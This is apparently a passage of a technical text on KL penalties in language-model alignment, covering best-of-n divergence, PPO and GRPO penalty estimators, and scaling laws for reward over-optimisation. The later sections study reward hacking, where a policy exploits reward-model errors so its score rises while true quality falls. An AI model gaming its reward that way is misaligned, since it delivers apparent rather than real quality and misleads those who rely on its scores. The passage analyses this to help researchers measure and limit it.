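In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Since the only setting is $n$, and training cannot fail where there is none, it makes a convenient yardstick. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference model is

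$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. To derive it, replace each response's score by its percentile $u$ among the reference model's responses. For a single sample $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives the formula.

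The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. When a response has an appreciable probability, it covers a range of percentiles, so the response does not determine the exact percentile. Discarding that information can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had used it as an equality. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

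The table applies best-of-n to the three-response example. Its last column gives the highest mean reward that any policy could reach at the same true divergence.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) | Mean reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

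The formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers. Beirami and colleagues show that at $n = 16$ it is at most 0.0005 nats too high if no response has a probability above one in a million. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers, they found it to be a loose upper bound even at $n$ of about 20. Published plots that rely on the formula may therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is.

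Best-of-n falls slightly short of the ideal curve here because it uses only the ranking of the responses, while the optimal policy uses the size of their rewards. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show that, for a single output, if all rewards differ, the two policies coincide only when the logarithm of a response's percentile increases linearly with its reward. They also prove that, for certain simplified models of text, the difference per token vanishes as responses get longer, provided $n$ grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer would need $e^{50}$ samples, so the theorem does not explain the good results at ordinary values of $n$.

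The gap can be wider in small examples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* plots one where best-of-n stays off the curve until $n$ is about 50. To fix this, the paper chooses among the $n$ samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$ for a temperature $\lambda$. This gets close to the curve if $\lambda$ is not too small.

Best-of-n is also practical only over short distances, and trained policies often go further. Drawing 1,000 samples per answer gives a divergence of at most 5.9 nats. One of the models that Ziegler and colleagues trained reached 10 nats, which would take best-of-n about 60,000 samples per answer.

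### The other axis

The vertical axis can be harder to interpret than the horizontal one. Proxy reward, the learned score that training optimises, is precise and takes little compute to measure, but outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly appear as improvements. Reward units are also arbitrary, so a gain of 2 under one reward model may be larger or smaller than a gain of 2 under another.

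Gold reward is a score that researchers trust and keep out of training, such as human ratings or scores from a stronger reward model. Plotting it alongside the training reward shows where over-optimisation begins. But a gold reward model also makes errors, and a policy that exploits errors shared by both reward models will score well on both.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. It ignores how much better the preferred response is. In the three-response example, raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would not change any given policy's win rate. In a safety example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a response that opens with a refusal but then supplies the malicious instructions may beat one that supplies them directly, though neither is safe. Win rate also flattens as it approaches 100%. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n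 can beat the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time when the reward model that selects the response also judges it. At $n = 16$ this limit is 94%, which leaves six points for all further improvement.

The choice of judge can change which method wins. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. DPO won 47% of the time when they asked GPT-4 which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time. Sampling temperature also matters, because lowering it makes the policy choose its most likely tokens more often. A win rate measured at temperature 0 and a divergence measured at temperature 1 describe two different distributions, so they should not be plotted as a single point.

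Held-out preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which a reward model, or the log-ratio of a policy trained with DPO, ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Measuring it doesn't require generating new text. Noisy labels limit the score. If each labeller picks the better response 84% of the time, even a perfect ranking would score only about 84%. A larger weakness is that the metric tests how a model ranks answers written by people or other models, so accuracy can rise while the policy's own answers get worse.

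## How reinforcement learning applies the penalty

The formula for the best policy gives the ideal probability of every response, but developers cannot set those probabilities one by one. Reinforcement learning instead moves the policy toward them in small steps, each based on a batch of responses the policy has just generated.

### One update

Suppose the policy answers a prompt with three tokens, and the reward model scores the answer 2. The trainer computes each token's log-probability under the policy and under the frozen reference model. It multiplies the difference by β, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from that token's reward. It adds the score of 2 only to the last token's reward.

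| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reward after the penalty | −0.05 | 0.01 | 1.88 |
| Total from this token onwards | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.88 |
| Advantage, if the expected total is 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The trainer credits each token with the sum of rewards and penalties from that point on, since a token cannot affect what came before it. In PPO, a second network predicts this sum. The *advantage* is the actual sum minus the prediction. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

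At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so only the reward affects the update. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, until it offsets the differences in reward. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C at β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. Reward minus penalty is then 0.77 for all three, so every advantage is zero and training stops. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that, at the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

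GRPO does not use the second network. Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also moves the penalty from the reward to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly.

### Choosing β, or letting it vary

The simplest choice is a constant β. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with a β of 0 or 2, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

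A constant β does not guarantee a particular distance, even on the same task. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore picked a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

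If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2% per batch. If the policy stays that far from the target, β doubles in 35 batches. The style runs had about 1,950 batches, so there was plenty of time to correct an error.

The correction can still come too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β began to lose reward mid-run because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, still uses adaptive control to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 per token. Its controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and the paper reports less overshoot than with a purely proportional rule.

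### Limiting each step and limiting the total

Generating responses is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. Ziegler and colleagues went over each batch four times. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, and the advantages become a less reliable guide as the difference grows.

PPO deals with this by *clipping*. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated it. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, and the clipping range is 20%. Raising the probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't increase it further either.

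Clipping starts over with each batch, so it does not limit how far the model moves in total. Ten batches that each raise a token's probability by 20% would take it from 0.10 to 0.62. The KL penalty always measures distance from the same frozen model, so it grows as the changes add up, but it does little to prevent a single oversized step.

The two restraints are easy to confuse, partly because a KL term can serve as either. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a KL penalty to GRPO but measures it from the policy that wrote the latest batch, so it limits step size, as clipping does. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. Some runs use neither restraint. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses no reference model and takes a single gradient step per batch, so clipping would have no effect. How far such a policy moves depends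 on the rewards, the learning rate and the number of steps.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that using both restraints separately holds the policy back. An update has to stay near the current policy and near the reference model, and the overlap between those two regions shrinks as training goes on. They replace the restraints with a weighted average of two KL penalties, giving a weight of $\alpha$ to the reference model and $1-\alpha$ to the current policy $\pi_t$. The best next policy is then

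$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage of response $y$. In effect, the update uses a moving reference somewhere between the original model and the current one.

Their method, DAR, does not use PPO to reach this policy. It samples responses from the current policy and trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, giving each response the weight

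$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first factor halves the weight of a response that has become 1,000 times more likely than it was under the reference model. The second factor, which grows with the response's advantage, can be very large, so the method caps the weight, and a cap of 20 worked best. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response whose advantage is only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches that cap if the first factor is near 1. The method then comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the better half of the policy's own responses.

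The main tests of DAR used Qwen2-7B, trained on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger Qwen model as the labeller and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. DAR's responses beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO came from summarisation, where DAR won 98.3% of the time and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness they were almost level, at 85.8% and 85.5%. In a second set of runs, with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 82.6% and the best competing method 76.7%.

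These results do not establish a better trade-off curve. He and colleagues plot reward against divergence, but for DAR the horizontal axis shows the weighted average of the two penalties. That average includes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance from the reference model, which makes DAR look closer to the reference than it is.

There is also a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Suppose every update reached its optimum exactly, with rewards on a fixed scale. Training would settle where $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$, and solving the equation above for that policy gives

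$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha\beta}.$$

This is the ordinary best policy with a penalty coefficient of $\alpha\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the pull towards the reference model is a tenth as strong as it would be with a coefficient of $\beta$, and the other penalty only slows the approach to this policy. Some pull is still necessary. When He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, responses became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-response marker.

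### A right average with a wrong gradient

Training minimises a penalty by following its gradient, but an accurate estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. The divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy affects both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Software that differentiates an estimate computed on a fixed batch accounts for the change in log-ratios but not the change in how often responses occur.

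The policy in the earlier example answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the reference model gives each 50%. The table shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A for two estimators, k1 (the plain log-ratio) and k3 (a less noisy version that is never negative). The correct gradient is 0.20. A positive gradient lowers the probability of A towards 50%.

| | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
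|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.06 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.04 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.01 | −2.15 | −0.20 |

k1 in the reward is correct. An estimate in the reward acts as a fixed number that makes the sampled response less attractive, and for k1 this accounts for the whole gradient.

k1 in the loss has no effect on average. The reference model's log-probability is a constant, so it disappears on differentiation. What remains is the gradient of the policy's own log-probability, which always averages zero. The penalty adds noise and nothing else, whatever the value of β.

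k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, does pull the policy back, but with the wrong strength. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that its gradient belongs to the other version of the divergence, the one weighted by the reference model. Training therefore heads for a different policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, that policy gives A, B and C 27%, 25% and 48%. Its mean reward is 1.21 at 0.49 nats, where the best possible is 1.23, so the loss in this case is small.

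k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way. Because k3 is never negative, it penalises a response for having become too rare as well as for having become too common. B is already a fifth as likely as it was under the reference model, and the penalty makes it rarer still.

Tang and Munos also point out that k2, half the squared log-ratio, has a biased average but gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, the opposite of k3.

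Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations in the table by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs, probably because of the noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better final models. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were a relative 6% higher than those of k3 in the loss on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

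The choice of gradient matters more when the policy moves further. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient produced similar curves of reward against divergence. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model that it initially differed from substantially. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss made little progress.

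### Later tokens and older responses

Real responses have many tokens, and an early token affects which ones follow. If a policy opens with an unusual phrase, it may continue with a whole paragraph that the reference model would almost never produce. A penalty in the loss treats each token separately, so the opening phrase is penalized only for its own departure from the reference model. Putting the penalty in the reward also counts the rest of the paragraph against that phrase, because each token's total includes the penalties on all later tokens, as in the first table.

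GRPO makes it hard to put the KL penalty in the reward. Yao and colleagues did so when training three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and all three collapsed. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty coefficient β, so even a tiny β produces large advantages. Shah and colleagues put k1 in the reward without this problem, but their algorithms did not divide by the standard deviation.

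Yao and colleagues instead compute GRPO's advantage from the original rewards, then subtract the penalties on the current and later tokens. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this method gave the best results on all six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a competition for school students, the model solved 45% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 22% with k3 in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did better on the same test with k3 in the loss, solving 51% of problems compared with 42%.

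A further error arises when an older version of the policy generated the responses, as happens after the first gradient step on a batch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, noted that GRPO's penalty does not correct for this mismatch. An *importance weight* corrects it by dividing the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it. DeepSeek multiplied k3 by this weight when training a large open model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

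The weight also corrects the gradient, because it contains the current policy's probability and differentiating it supplies the missing effect. On fresh samples, the corrected gradient is the sum of the two k3 rows in the table, which equals the k1-in-reward row for each sample (0.06 for A and 1.45 for B). The correction matters most for tokens that have become very rare. If the policy gave B a probability of 0.1%, plain k3 in the loss would multiply B's gradient by 499, and the corrected version would multiply it by 6.2. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, multipliers as large as 499 make updates noisy and gradually degrade the policy's samples. The correction still works token by token, so it does not account for the effect of early tokens on later ones.

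### Weaker penalties for checkable rewards

DeepSeek varies the strength of the KL penalty to suit the domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results. The Allen Institute for AI used no KL penalty when it trained its open model Olmo 3 on checkable rewards. Smaller projects have also left it out. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) omits the penalty but keeps clipping. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

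Mathematics needs less anchoring because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. The program applies the same test however unusual the reasoning is, whereas a reward model is reliable only near its training data. Moving far from the reference model therefore does not by itself make the reward less accurate, and the penalty may only suppress useful new ways of reasoning. In Shah and colleagues' stable runs, a lower β gave higher mathematics scores.

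A checker that scores only the final answer can still reward a response that rambles for pages or mixes languages, so DeepSeek adds separate rewards for length and for keeping to one language.

The penalty can also help training with checkable rewards, for reasons unrelated to the rewards' accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles using responses from policies up to 20 updates old, a common arrangement when separate machines generate responses and train the model. Some runs were unstable without a penalty, and a small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilized them. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with and without k3 in the loss. The penalty improved the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on all six benchmarks but lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on all six.

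### An entropy bonus instead of a reference model

With a learned reward, removing the reference model is riskier. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested a popular substitute, a bonus for *entropy*, which is a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. The KL penalty already contains such a bonus:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

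The first term on the right favours responses that are improbable under the policy, which keeps the policy's output varied, and the second favours responses that are probable under the reference model. An entropy bonus keeps only the first term, so it rewards improbable nonsense as much as an unusual but good summary. Çağatan and Akgün also divided the bonus by the length of the response, since the policy could otherwise increase it just by writing more.

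The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts with a learned reward model and judged by GPT-4o-mini. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, all three models quickly over-optimised with the entropy bonus, regardless of the bonus's size. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest improved on its supervised baseline, but it did about as well without the bonus, so the low learning rate probably kept it stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its supervised baseline. Each setting was run only once, so the odd result for the middle size may be partly chance.

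With a well-chosen KL penalty, divergence from the reference model rose early and then increased slowly. With the entropy bonus, divergence grew roughly linearly for the smallest and largest models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar divergences but over-optimised badly, so no single level of divergence was safe for all three models.

The divergence between successive policies stayed bounded under the KL penalty but kept increasing under the entropy bonus, despite the lower learning rates. Çağatan and Akgün narrowed the clipping range to as little as 0.01% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the policy still drifted and over-optimised. They also tried reversing the sign of the entropy bonus, so that the reward favoured less varied output. That prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶, but in the 2.8-billion-parameter model small coefficients stalled learning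 and larger ones led to over-optimisation again.

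## When further optimisation lowers true quality

Suppose a reward model has learned that longer summaries are better. That holds for most of the summaries labellers compared, because short ones leave things out, but a summary can also be too long. Let $t$ be a summary's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average, and suppose that lengths are normally distributed. The reward model gives each summary a score of $t$, but the summary's true quality is $t - t^2/4$, which peaks at $t = 2$. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.94 among the reference model's summaries, so testing the reward model on those summaries would reveal little wrong with it.

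By the square-root law, the best policy at a divergence of $K$ nats raises the average score by $\sqrt{2K}$. For the same policy, the gain in quality is the change in the average of $t - t^2/4$, which is $\sqrt{2K} - K/2$.

| KL (nats) | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

The reward model is a useful guide up to 2 nats. Beyond that, its score keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that, far from the reward model's training data, the score depends mostly on superficial traits that used to accompany quality.

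Random error in the score would not by itself make true quality fall. If the score were quality plus independent normal noise with the same variance as quality, half of every gain in score would be a real gain in quality, however far optimisation continued.

### Replacing the labellers with a model

Tracking true quality through a whole training run takes far more human labels than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

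Gold reward rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The summary-length example has exactly the best-of-n form, with $a = 1.41$ and $b = 0.5$. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues think that random error mostly lowers $a$, while $b$ reflects reward models failing on unfamiliar text.

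Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL, so the decline is more gradual. This second formula probably fails for very small $d$, because its slope is infinite at zero. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6 nats, then used it to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. This is much more convincing evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data alone would be.

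Larger proxies reduced over-optimisation, and $b$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas training on four times as many brought a substantial one. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, having started from a higher level, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

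PPO took a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the policy, and also to over-optimise it. A divergence that is harmful for best-of-n may therefore be safe for PPO. KL can increase through changes that do not affect reward, so it is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised against a reward model.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, which had the same effect as ending the run sooner. This result counts against the usual justification for the penalty, although they caution that it may be sensitive to their training settings. Optimising the penalised objective yields the most proxy reward per nat of divergence, and in these runs the extra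 proxy reward came from the proxy's errors.

The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers divide a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

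Four stages would add $1.39\,bd$ to the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many stages.

The gold and proxy models share an architecture and much of their training, so they probably share some errors, which the experiment would not detect. It also does not measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### The same hump without a reward model

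Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that further optimisation can also lower true quality in direct methods such as DPO, even though these have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin, and SLiC uses a loss that becomes zero once the margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

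For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as divergence from the reference model increased. Runs with a low β often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model for the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation.

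The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well.

For a given model size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking preference pairs was clearly related to win rate, so the usual training statistics would not have warned a developer that quality was falling.

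These methods can over-optimise because the policy is its own reward model. They treat the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of a response, and the loss depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair, so all other responses are unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then minimises the DPO loss, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 0.5% each and puts 99% on C, which may be nonsense.

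A reward model trained on those two labels would have no information about C either. But in RLHF the policy samples C once C becomes common, and the KL term then penalises it. Ordinary DPO never samples from the policy, so it doesn't detect the change. This can also happen without conflicting labels. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences other than the chosen and rejected responses.

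### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one for the best gold reward a policy can reach. With $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the gain grows as the square root of $\log M$ or of $K$, whichever is smaller. More exactly, it is at most

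$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward and $p$, as before, is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

The KL half is the square-root law. The data half starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only the average reward. In the best case, the labels reveal the exact rewards of the compared responses and the policy picks the best relevant one. Let $G$ be the amount by which that response beats the average, or zero if none does. Then, for any positive number $t$, $e^{tG}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all the relevant responses. For a normal reward, each term of that sum averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, and so

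$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[G]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tG}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ makes the right-hand side $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise a KL budget on the scale of $\log(pM)$ nats. The bound holds for noisy labels too.

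It is also close to achievable. Developers could use all $M$ comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and have the policy choose the best relevant one. The logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, so for large datasets and budgets this gets at least about 71% of the maximum gain.

Suppose a team goes from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, and every comparison is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$). The limit set by the data rises from 4.17 standard deviations to 5.16, or about 24%, for a hundred times the labelling cost. The KL budget needed to use the data rises from 8.7 nats to 13.3. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the same increase in data raises the limit from 2.87 to 4.17, or 45%.

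To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. The prompts came from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the responses. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team measured the highest attainable gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n and by reweighting the samples according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

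A linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, depending on the proxy's size, the method and whether the labels were noisy. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$.

That is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ have nearly the same shape over the range tested. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the same setting, and it fit slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The line's slope and intercept were fitted to the data, so the fit does not test the predicted size of the gain. The experiment used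 no human labels and trained no policy, and its 8,192 samples limited it to about 8 nats of best-of-n optimisation.

The theory explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses a proxy that scores each response by its average gold reward given the labels. This proxy is right on average about any policy's responses, so optimising it never reduces expected gold reward. Real reward models do worse because they may give a response a high score even when there is little evidence about it.

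### Whether a limit on KL is enough

A KL limit at least bounds the loss of true quality. If true quality is normally distributed under the reference model, the square-root law applies to losses as well as gains. A policy half a nat from the reference can then lose at most one standard deviation of quality, but at 10 nats it could lose 4.5.

The cap fails if quality itself has a heavy lower tail. A different problem arises if the reward model's errors have a heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with almost no divergence from the reference model. If quality has a light tail, extremely high scores consist almost entirely of error, and such a policy may be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

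Kwa and colleagues' own tests found no heavy tails in the reward models they examined. Even with heavy tails, the theorem does not show that training will find the harmful policies, which are only one family among many that score well. Reinforcement learning can make an extremely rare response more likely only after the policy has sampled it. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap has a drawback where extremes matter. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

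However, light-tailed error is not enough to make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty keeps raising true quality, without limit if quality is unbounded. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on quality.

They give an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of average quality, get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all others perfectly. Only one response in a billion is good enough to deserve a score above 6, but about one in a thousand is mediocre and scores above 6 because of a large positive error. Among responses scoring above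 6, the mediocre ones therefore outnumber the superb ones by roughly a million to one. Raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse.

A KL penalty does not prevent further optimisation from lowering true quality, because it penalises equally rare responses equally, whatever their quality. A developer could stop training at the divergence where true quality peaks, but finding that point requires a way to measure true quality.

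### Chi-squared penalties

Two groups of researchers propose replacing KL, or supplementing it, with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. The table compares them when one response becomes more common and all the others become less common by the same factor.

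| Change in the response's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 249 |
| One in a million to one in a thousand | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| One in a trillion to one in a million | 0.00001 | 1.0 |

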